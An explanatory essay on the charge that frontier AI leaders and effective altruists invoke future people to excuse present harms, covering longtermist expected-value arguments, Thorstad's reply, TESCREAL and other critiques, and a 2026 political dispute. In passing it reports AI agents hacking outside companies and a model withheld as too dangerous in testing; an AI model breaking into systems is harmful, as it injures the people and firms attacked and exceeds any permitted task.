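# The accusation that AI leaders use the welfare of future people to excuse present harms

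## What is the accusation against AI leaders?

Critics accuse the leaders of frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies of using the welfare of future people to excuse harm to people alive now. These companies develop the most capable general AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The harms include pollution, exploitative labour and injury to users. The future people may be the trillions who could live over the coming millennia, or they may be today's patients, who could be cured in ten years by a drug that AI helped to find. Academics on the left, the Catholic Church and officials of the Trump administration have each made a version of the accusation. Critics often extend it to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find out how money and time can do the most good.

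Effective altruism became a target in American national politics in September 2026. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The administration fears that warnings about AI will bring regulation and slow the industry down. Critics on the left make nearly the opposite complaint. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, written by researchers opposed to the industry's current direction, says that the people most vocal about extinction have done as much as anyone to speed the industry up.

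### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruists usually trace their ideas to *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), an essay on famine in East Bengal by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. The principle behind this judgment is that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it, whether the child is ten yards away or ten thousand miles. Singer explained that the phrase about sacrifice rules out, among other things, "doing something that is wrong in itself". The principle therefore asks the passer-by to give up something of his own, but does not tell him to wrong a third person to save the child.

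Organisations came much later. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had been researching charities in their spare time, left their jobs and raised $300,000 to found GiveWell. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, private foundations had refused to share what they knew about which charities work. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities. More than 9,000 people had signed the pledge by December 2024, according to the EA Forum. The movement at first focused on global poverty, and Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends it, told AFP that its three big causes are now global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk.

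*Effective altruism*, an encyclopedia entry by MacAskill and Pummer, defines the project as trying to do the most good "without violating any side-constraints". A side constraint is a moral rule, such as not killing or defrauding people, that limits what anyone may do even for a good result. The definition does not guarantee that people will follow such rules. In 2024, Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he went into finance to make a fortune he could give away, was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

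Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. MacAskill's definitions of the two views, in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism*, differ by one word: improving the long-run future is "a" key priority in the weaker view and "the" key priority in the stronger one. A person can hold the weaker view and still think that many other things matter as much. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) suggest in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the far future begins about 100 years after the moment of decision.

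The argument for the strong view depends on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. A poker player with a one-in-four chance of winning a $200 pot, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $50 before subtracting the cost of the bet. Greaves and MacAskill apply the same calculation to lives. They estimate that saving a life with bednets against malaria costs roughly $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. The smallest scenario they tabulate, in which humanity stays on Earth for a million years, contains 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) future lives. Suppose, for illustration, that spending $100 another way lowered the probability of human extinction by one in a trillion. Its expected value in that scenario would be 10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>−12</sup> = 100 lives, or 4,000 times that of the bednets. Nobody can measure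 a change of one in a trillion in the probability of extinction, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether anyone should act on such numbers.

Extinction matters so much in this calculation because it would prevent all later lives. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Longtermists commonly give engineered pandemics and AI that does not share human values as the leading examples. Much of their worry about AI comes from rationalism, a movement that formed online around the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the explainer in The Standard, Yudkowsky began arguing in the 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone. Some people who shared this worry went to work at the frontier AI companies.

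Those companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions differ. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI Now Institute points to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which AGI arrives when AI can create $100 billion in profits. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to hold anyone to a promise about what AGI will do for the world.

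### The accusation in four claims

Critics tend to put the accusation in a single phrase. The author of The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes the movement's central premise as close to a "moral permission structure" for the rich and powerful, while granting that this is not true of everyone in it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism, that they say drive the pursuit of AGI. In the abstract of their 2024 paper on the subject, Gebru and Torres charge that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Taken apart, a phrase like either of these contains four claims:

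1. AI, or the production of it, is harming people now.
2. A particular leader or company is responsible for the harm.
3. That leader or company appeals to the welfare of people in the future.
4. The appeal excuses the harm, or weakens accountability for it.

The accusation combines four claims, and an invented case shows how each could be false. A company runs gas turbines to power a data centre on the edge of a town, and residents report more asthma. The chief executive is reported as telling a public meeting that the model being trained there will help to cure cancer. The first claim is that people are being harmed now, but air monitors and hospital records might show no change since the turbines started. The second is that the company is responsible, but the asthma might come from an older power station upwind. The third is that the chief executive appealed to the welfare of future people,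 but the line about cancer might be a reporter's gloss on a speech about jobs and tax revenue. Even if those three claims are true, the fourth, that the appeal serves to excuse the harm, would be false if the company had already fitted filters, paid the residents' medical bills and obeyed the regulator's orders.

A company can be cleared of the accusation and still be responsible for harm. If the chief executive never mentioned cancer, the third and fourth claims fail, and so does the accusation, but the company still has to answer for any asthma it caused.

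Real cases rarely include evidence for all four claims. The AI Now Institute's example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. According to its researchers, Schmidt dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change, so it is better to build more data centres and let AGI solve the problem. This account strongly supports the third claim, although the step from data centres to AGI is the institute's paraphrase of Schmidt's reasoning. The second claim needs separate support, since Schmidt has not run Google since 2011. The fourth would need evidence that somebody escaped a cost or a rule because of the argument.

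A longtermist text is also no substitute for a leader's own words. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he is not part of effective altruism, according to AFP's explainer. His denial does not settle what he believes, but a critic who wants to show that he excuses harm by pointing to the far future needs an example of him doing so.

Excusing a harm is different from ignoring it or openly trading it off against a benefit. A chief executive who never mentions the asthma is ignoring it, which may be worse for the residents than any argument would be but requires no theory about the future. If the chief executive instead tells the meeting that the turbines are making some people ill, that the company judges the research worth it, and that it will pay for treatment, that is an open trade-off. It may still be wrong, especially if the residents never agreed to bear the harm or if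 a side constraint forbids imposing it on them. But it puts the harm on the record, so residents can dispute the weighing and a court can use the admission. The chief executive would be excusing the harm by saying that a company close to curing cancer should not have to answer for its turbines. The fourth claim is about excuses of this kind, so a critic who has shown only silence or an open trade-off has not yet established it.

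### Three arguments and a claim about attention

AI leaders who appeal to the future can do so in different ways. Critics of longtermism usually have in mind the magnitude argument, which holds that future people could be so numerous that their interests outweigh present losses. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a review in The New Republic of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, attributes to longtermists the view that present suffering pales "to near-insignificance" beside the value to come. Those are the reviewer's words, not MacAskill's, and whether the philosophers' arguments permit harming anyone is a separate question. Evidence that an AI leader relies on the magnitude argument would be a statement or internal document in which that leader weighs a particular present harm against the number of people yet to be born.

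Promises of cures do not fit this description. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reported that Amodei said in a November 2026 video for Anthropic's investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade. He had been saying something similar for two years. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), an early reader's response to his essay on the benefits of AI, highlighted his prediction that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Hindustan Times' *AI could end all diseases in the next 10 years* reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an end to all disease was perhaps achievable "within the next decade or so".

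Most of the people whom a cure would help within ten years are alive today, and many of them are already ill. Later generations would benefit too, but someone who gives no weight to the year 3000 could still accept the promise. So it is not a longtermist argument, and objections to longtermism do not apply to it. The objections that do apply are about medicine. NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* reported that Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the drugmaker Vertex, called such timelines "complete BS". Others in the industry point out that testing in animals and people takes up most of the 10 to 12 years needed to develop a drug. Amodei was speaking to investors about what the company might achieve, not replying to anyone who had accused it of harm. His remark supports a near-term form of the third claim but does not by itself support the fourth.

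People make the delay argument when they use the promise of cures to oppose caution, on the grounds that slowing AI would let people die whom AI would have saved. To support this argument, they would need a defensible estimate of how many deaths a given delay adds, after allowing for the trials and approvals that new treatments would still need.

Warnings of catastrophe, like promises of cures, need not depend on longtermism. More than eight billion people are alive today, so a 1 percent chance that AI kills all of them amounts to over 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. A longtermist will think the loss far greater, but a leader who says that preventing such a disaster justifies some harm today may be thinking only of people who are already alive.

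The race argument usually starts from the warning that less careful people would build the technology anyway, and concludes that careful people should build it first. *La idea más importante del siglo* (2026), an Economist leader published in Spanish by Infobae, says that effective altruists helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood the dangers of AI should control its development. It adds that they probably sped AI up by creating more laboratories and so more competition. Evidence for the race argument would have to show that rivals would have reached the same capabilities at about the same time, and that having the careful company in front made the outcome safer.

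Critics say that AI leaders and effective altruists distract from present harms, because talk of future catastrophe draws attention, money or lawmaking away from them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is close to effective altruism and rejects the claim, describes it as the view that every inch of newsprint about extinction is an inch taken from "plagiarism and water use". Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with no tie to the big companies are just as worried, and that Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the companies invented the worry as a diversion, but a weaker one to critics who say only that the diversion happens, since sincere people can also crowd out other subjects. Evidence for the claim would be a measurable fall in coverage, funding or lawmaking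 on present harms as talk of catastrophe rose, with some reason to think the rise caused the fall.

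## Who makes the accusation, and what does each critic mean?

Gebru and Torres give the most detailed academic version of the accusation. In their 2024 paper in the online journal First Monday, they argue that the goal of building AGI, which many companies share, descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children.

### Eugenics and the language of safety

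*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. Eugenics began in the wake of Darwin with Francis Galton. He and his followers wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. Eugenic thinking revived in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres connect the two periods through transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds. They trace this belief to twentieth-century eugenicists.

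Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres argue that the other six ideologies in TESCREAL are closely linked to transhumanism. Extropians were an early group of transhumanists who shared an email list in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect intelligent machines to set off a runaway cycle of technological progress, and modern cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

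The later eugenicists say they have nothing to do with the old discrimination. Gebru and Torres doubt this, and cite offensive statements by prominent figures, support for the work of Charles Murray, whom they associate with scientific racism, and a preoccupation with IQ. The philosopher Alice Crary's 2023 essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism* gives two more examples. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", apologised in January 2023 for an anti-Black email he had written in the mid-1990s. Nick Beckstead argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive. He later added a note saying that he does not think those lives are intrinsically more valuable and that public health should generally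 put worse-off countries first.

Sharing an origin with eugenics does not make a view wrong. Galton also gave statistics the idea of regression, and a doctor who uses regression to analyse a drug trial is not practising eugenics. The shared origin matters if the old attitudes survive and affect what companies build. The examples show that some influential people have expressed such attitudes, or have reasoned in ways that favour the rich. To connect such thinking with a harmful product, a critic would also have to show that it changed a decision, such as which data a company used or whom it tested the product on.

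The label also covers people who disagree about nearly everything a government might do. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes the beliefs as loosely connected and asks whether the term is informative. Gebru and Torres's list of influential figures includes Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI to advance faster. Their inclusion on the list does not help predict how either man would respond to a bill on AI safety.

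Torres replies that accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible, and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, quotes this view on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The two camps may hope for the same distant future, but they want different things over the next few years, which is the period a regulator has to deal with. Gebru and Torres also accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these ideologies, but maintain that the ideologies drive the race.

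Gebru and Torres's charge about "safety" does not depend on the history of eugenics. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what loads it must carry. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design an adequate test for a system meant to do anything, so a company cannot deliver the "safe AGI" it promises. In their view, describing AGI as a safety problem lets the company present itself as humanity's protector while it sells unsafe products and gathers power.

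Companies can test general systems for some dangers. The Economist, in an editorial that Hindustan Times also ran as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, reported that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI scrapped plans to release its latest model because it appeared too dangerous in testing. A safety policy that leads a company to cancel a product launch is hard to describe as mere evasion. But the objection still has some force, because a model could pass every test for catastrophic danger and still give a patient harmful advice.

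Gebru's institute also studies the poorly paid workers on whom the AI industry depends, many of them in the global South. She told Time that people like to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and that this belief is "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on". If she is right, companies escape scrutiny by keeping these workers out of sight, which they can do without mentioning future generations.

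### Money and reputation

Crary criticizes longtermist moral theory and the reasons rich people like it. She argues that longtermists inherit from utilitarianism the habit of adding up wellbeing from a detached standpoint, from which she thinks injustice is invisible. Understanding a protest for Indigenous rights, for example, requires knowing how particular institutions took land and kept it, and a total of wellbeing leaves that history out. In her view, longtermism succeeds with donors less because of its arguments than because it offers no grounds for criticizing the institutions in which they made their fortunes.

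Her main example is climate change. MacAskill and Toby Ord, in their books on the long-term future, discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements on emissions, but rank rogue AI and engineered pathogens as more likely to end humanity. She objects that this ranking makes the deaths and displacement that warming already causes seem less urgent. She adds that these harms fall mostly on groups with long histories of mistreatment.

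Some effective altruists reply that they could in principle evaluate social movements, or use the qualitative evidence that sociologists collect. Crary answers that their detached method rules this out. That seems too strong, because a researcher comparing two school programmes can include the lasting effects of an old segregation law if somebody has documented them. More plausibly, the method undercounts whatever is hard to measure, which often includes a history of dispossession. Crary makes the same criticism of strong longtermism and the weaker view, although it fits the weaker view less well.

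In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk given in Delft in April 2026, Crary (2026) described what longtermism does for AI companies as "reputation-laundering". She compared it to a gas company advertising its work with conservationists. She argued that longtermists present AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project, and so encourage everyone to play down the industry's harms.

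She also disputes the usual history, in which longtermism is a late branch of effective altruism. Bostrom joined the extropians' email list as a graduate student, and in 2003 he argued that reducing risks to humanity's expansion into space should be the top moral priority. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a post about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill gave their movement its name. These origins don't settle whether longtermism is true, but they do affect how far an outsider should treat longtermist philosophers as independent judges of the AI industry, especially when people who made their money in technology fund their institutes.

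Her best evidence that an AI leader accepts the magnitude argument comes from Elon Musk's posts in 2022. He shared Bostrom's 2003 article with the comment that it was "likely the most important paper ever written", and called MacAskill's book a close match for his own philosophy. He founded xAI the following year. The posts show what he admired, but he was not answering a complaint about anything his companies had done.

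Donations to longtermist groups are harder to interpret. Musk gave $14 million to the Future of Life Institute, a longtermist organisation that in 2023 published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. Someone who only wanted to improve the reputation of AI companies would have little reason to fund a group that called for a pause in their work.

Crary said in the talk that it was unclear why anyone should expect language models to become "agentic", but this doubt has aged badly. By September, Curi and Caputo (2026) were reporting in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that AI agents had hacked outside companies. Still, Crary uses "agentic" to mean able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, and a program may not need that ability to break into a company. Her moral argument doesn't depend on whether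 AI becomes agentic, because it concerns harm that AI is already doing.

In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach describe a possible motive for funding long-term thinkers. They ask the reader to imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that does harm now and might one day wipe out humanity. The billionaire worries that governments will regulate the present harms and cut into profits, so he or she pays to raise the profile of thinkers who study extinction and makes extravagant claims about distant benefits. The public comes to believe that somebody is dealing with the threat of extinction and puts up with the immediate problems.

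Kaspersen and Wallach, writing for Carnegie Council, say that this strategy is particularly evident in AI. They point out that institutes studying existential risk from AGI get much of their money from billionaires who are building AI, while researchers who study harmful products already on the market struggle to find funding. They do not doubt that philosophers such as MacAskill mean well, and the strategy works just as well if they do. But a donor who sincerely feared extinction would produce the same funding pattern. A letter or grant record showing that a donor hoped to head off regulation would distinguish the two motives, but Kaspersen and Wallach do not cite one.

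In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker argues that the futures technology billionaires promise, such as superintelligent machines and colonies in space, are mostly fantasy, and that believing in them lets the billionaires feel justified in neglecting present problems. If he is right about the science, people today are giving something up for nothing. His case is weakest on AI itself, where The Economist's editorial, though unsympathetic to effective altruists, credits them with repeatedly predicting rapid progress correctly.

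The journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI*. She argues that the companies take data, land and water, rely on cheap labour in poorer countries, and justify this with a mission to benefit humanity, much as colonisers claimed to be civilising the people they ruled. Much of the book is reporting on the workers and communities involved, so it bears directly on whether AI is harming people now. The comparison with empires is less exact, because a worker in Kenya who labels data can refuse the contract, while a colonial subject often could not refuse labour. Being able to refuse may help little, though, where other jobs are scarce.

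### Leo XIV on "necessary sacrifices"

Pope Leo XIV made the Catholic version of the accusation in May 2026 in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching). In paragraph 117, he argues that once people treat the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they more easily accept that some lives are less useful or less worthy. They may then begin to justify "necessary sacrifices" in the name of progress and to place the burden on the most vulnerable.

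Leo is writing about transhumanism and posthumanism, whose more radical followers expect humanity to merge with machines and enter a new stage of evolution. He does not name longtermism. A few pages earlier, he says that justice includes a responsibility toward future generations, and that progress is not genuine if it harms them. So paragraph 117 is not an argument against caring about future people. It applies to a transhumanist who hopes to live to 200 and never thinks about the year 3000, but it hardly applies to a longtermist who wants to prevent a pandemic next century and leave human nature as it is.

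Leo is warning about where a way of thinking can lead. He places these ideas in "some centers of technological power" but does not accuse a particular company or executive of sacrificing anyone. A transhumanist could reply that someone can want sharper hearing without thinking a deaf person's life is worth less. Leo's deeper reason is religious. He believes people often grow through illness, old age and other limits, a view many secular critics of AI would reject. He does say it is right to relieve suffering, so he does not object to the hope of curing cancer in itself.

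His complaint about power does not depend on theology. He says that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values. He also asks for accountability, meaning that it must be possible to identify someone who can justify a decision and repair the harm it causes. Like Gebru, he draws attention to the hidden and often exploited workers behind AI systems.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

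The public dispute began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Coxon said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

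Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon was accusing the companies of endangering people alive now and using the race argument as their excuse.

Jacob Coxon's resignation is better evidence of what people inside the companies believe than of any particular harm. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. He left two months before his shares would have vested, which counts against a financial motive, although he kept his equity in OpenAI.

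In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) granted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt, but claimed that Coxon had held it before joining either company and had timed his exit with help from an effective altruist network. Even if that is true, it does not rebut Hubinger, who still worked there. The dispute also shows that TESCREAL is a broad label, since it groups Goertzel, who published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, with the people he was attacking.

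By the middle of September, after the hacking incidents, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Musk had also called for slower development. The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes the Pentagon's post about "Americanism" and also reports that the under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. In a later post, the Pentagon promised that the United States would "NEVER" be an effective-altruist country.

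Administration officials also rely on a prediction when they argue that caution now would let China win the race later. Critics demand evidence from Amodei when he promises cures, and a resident who wants a rule on a data centre could fairly ask these officials for the same kind of evidence.

In the week of 24 September, a memo that expanded the slogan into a list of charges circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained it and reported that a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House had written it. The author accused effective altruists of putting "future hypothetical people over the living", foreigners over citizens and shrimp over families, and named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network.

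The memo's charge about foreigners is better supported than its charge about future people. Effective altruists try to count a stranger abroad equally with a neighbour, and because money often goes further in poor countries, much of their giving leaves the United States. An American who thinks charity should begin at home has a real disagreement with them. The charge about future people applies, at most, to those who accept strong longtermism. *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?*, a hostile essay published by Dossier, goes further and claims that longtermists let the magnitude argument override the rights of the living. Only the philosophers' own texts can settle whether that is true.

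The Economist followed with an editorial in October, which called the administration's attacks too crude and described the movement as "admirable, but dangerous". It argued that nobody can reliably add up the interests of billions of people, and that in any such sum even a small chance of extinction outweighs every present concern. People who make such calculations may also lose sight of the dignity of individuals. The Economist added that French revolutionaries and Lenin also believed they were acting for humanity.

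Its writers fear that effective altruists in Silicon Valley will gain great power through AI while believing that only they can be trusted with it. That is close to Leo's complaint that a few people choose the values, and it would remain a problem even if all the effective altruists' calculations were correct. The writers consider this a more practical worry than a return of the guillotine, which they do not expect. They describe no case in which an effective altruist at an AI company used future people to excuse an injury.

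Peter Singer replied to the administration on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He pointed to $1.4 billion that donors, guided by evaluators such as GiveWell, had directed to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. In November Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave a milder answer to the news agency AFP, in a story Khaleej Times ran as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" that people genuinely misinterpret them. He added that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years.

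If Robinson is right about the money, the memo's description is wrong for the movement as a whole, and The Economist has a weaker case for suggesting that concern for the distant future takes resources from today's good causes. Money that goes to AI safety might still have gone to the poor, though. Donations to malaria charities also do not answer Crary's objection, since she thinks effective altruists ignore unjust institutions even when they are helping living people. Nor do the donations show how the head of an AI company responds when someone blames its product for an injury. Robinson's organisation supports the movement but does not direct it, and it cannot answer for the companies.

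### Tighter control or less regulation

The critics use similar words about the future, but they want governments to do opposite things.

| Critic | Who is at risk | What the critic wants |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres | Exploited workers and marginalised groups | AI systems with narrow, well-defined uses |
| Crary | People who suffer injustice and environmental damage now | Less private money in politics, journalism and education |
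| Carnegie Council authors | People harmed by AI already in use | Governance of AI's near-term uses |
| Leo XIV | The most vulnerable | Strong laws, independent oversight and, at times, a slower pace |
| Coxon | Everyone alive | An end to private companies deciding alone |
| Trump administration | Americans, if China pulls ahead | Faster AI development and less regulation |

Suppose Congress considered a bill that required an independent body to test every powerful model before release. Leo has asked for oversight of that kind, and Coxon would at least see the decision taken away from the companies. Gebru and Torres might object that no test can cover a system with undefined uses, and that a certificate would help the company look responsible. The administration would probably oppose the bill, arguing that it would help China. A senator who complained in the debate about "future hypothetical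 people" could want either a stricter law or no law.

The critics on the left and in the administration also disagree about what the movement's donors want. Kaspersen and Wallach suspect that rich people fund long-term thinkers to prevent AI regulation, while Sacks complains that the same circle of organisations is pushing for it. Records showing that those organisations lobbied for strict rules would support Sacks and count against Kaspersen and Wallach's suspicion, unless the rules covered only future catastrophes and replaced laws on present harms.

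## Does longtermist ethics allow harming people now for the sake of the future?

The magnitude argument starts from a count of future people. The best-known count is in Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live here. Whether they outweigh the living depends on how long humanity is likely to last, and on whether producing a better overall outcome is enough to make an action right.

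### Bostrom's arithmetic and Thorstad's reply

Bostrom calculates the value of lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>. The expected gain is 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or a hundred million. He considers this figure conservative because it leaves out people who might live on other planets and minds that might run on computers.

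The calculation assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, that a life in the distant future is worth as much as a similar life today, and that it makes no difference whether a person already exists or will exist only because of what we do. Bostrom states these assumptions openly, but many people doubt the last one. A couple who decide not to have a child have done nothing like letting a child die, and someone who reasons this way may count extinction mainly as the deaths of the eight billion people alive when it happens.

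Bostrom adds that one might argue from these numbers that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has more expected value than directly saving a billion lives. He is comparing two ways of helping people, neither of which involves injuring anyone, though critics understandably find the comparison chilling. From it he draws a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which tells altruists to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He says there are clearly other moral ends, but he does not explain which of them would stop an altruist from hurting people to lower the risk. The expected-value calculation does not settle this either, because causing a death and failing to prevent one have the same weight in it.

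The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the expected-value method for the sake of argument and still gets a much smaller number. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he points out that people who prioritize existential risk usually think it is high, about 20 percent this century. If it stays that high, humanity will probably not last long enough for 10<sup>16</sup> more people to be born.

His basic model gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v*, plus a 1 − *r* chance of gaining *v* again in the next century, a (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> chance in the century after that, and so on, for an expected total of *v*/*r*. An action that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*, so its expected value is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Even removing all of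 this century's risk is therefore worth only as much as one century of human life.

If *r* = 0.2 and *v* = 10<sup>10</sup> lives, Bostrom's cut of 10<sup>−8</sup> removes a fraction 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> of a 20 percent risk, so it is worth 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>10</sup> = 500 lives. Saving 500 people is still good, but the figure is 200,000 times smaller than Bostrom's. Bostrom's total depends on civilisation lasting ten million centuries, and a civilisation that runs a 20 percent risk every century has about one chance in five billion of lasting even 100.

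Reducing the risk is therefore less valuable if the risk is high. The same cut would be worth a hundred times as much if the risk were 0.2 percent a century. Thorstad tries several ways to recover the larger value. He lets the value of a century grow with the square of its distance from now, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first, and finds that removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk is still worth less than five present centuries. He also considers an action that cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century at once, which would be worth only five-ninths of a present century.

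Reducing risk now would be worth more if risk later fell sharply. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power. In his account, civilisations that survive this period become much safer. The table applies Thorstad's method to a cut of 10<sup>−8</sup> in this century's risk, with 10 billion lives in each century.

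| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved by the cut |
|---|---|
| 20 percent in every century | 500 |
| 20 percent this century, then 1 in 1,000 per century | 100,000 |
| 20 percent this century, then 1 in a million per century | 100 million |

Only the last row gets back to Bostrom's figure, and its assumption of a one-in-a-million risk per century is demanding. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that mass extinctions happen every 30 to 100 million years. The assumed risk matches the lower end of that rate, so human technology would have to add almost nothing to the natural danger. A longer dangerous period would also shrink the result. Ten more centuries at 20 percent risk per century would leave about a tenth of it. Thorstad thinks the time-of-perils hypothesis lacks good support. Some people hope that a safe superintelligence would protect humanity from later dangers, but new inventions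 could just as well keep creating them.

But a longtermist does not have to be confident that the risk will fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would seem overconfident to put either a very high or a very low probability on humanity surviving a billion years. Suppose someone gives the last row of the table a 1 percent chance and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20 percent. The cut is then worth about a million lives, nearly all of them from that 1 percent chance. Thorstad's model can therefore still produce the large numbers, but it shows how heavily they depend on a hopeful guess about later centuries.

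A donor's choice can depend on that guess. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. In their smallest scenario, with 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, this saves a billion lives in expectation, while the same money spent on bednets saves 250,000. If the risk stays at 20 percent a century, the AI spending saves 500,000 lives in expectation, which is twice as many as bednets rather than 4,000 times as many.

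### Which outcomes are best, and what people ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism in two versions. The first, about value, holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every near-best option overall is also near-best for the far future. The second, about duty, holds that people ought to choose such an option. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. For example, a person could agree that secretly infecting a few prisoners to test a vaccine would shorten an epidemic and save the most lives, yet still think it wrong. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen calls this a "logical gap" between the two claims. Side constraints may forbid the best option, and people may also be free to decline it when it demands too great a personal sacrifice.

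Greaves and MacAskill use what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument to move from claims about which option is best to claims about what people ought to do. Its main premise, in the 2021 version of their paper, is that one ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, "there are no serious side-constraints", and the people choosing have only comparatively minor claims to favour their own interests. The second premise is that today's most important decisions meet these conditions. Their clearest examples are where to give money already set aside for charity and which career to take up. A graduate who becomes an AI safety researcher instead of a development economist has wronged nobody.

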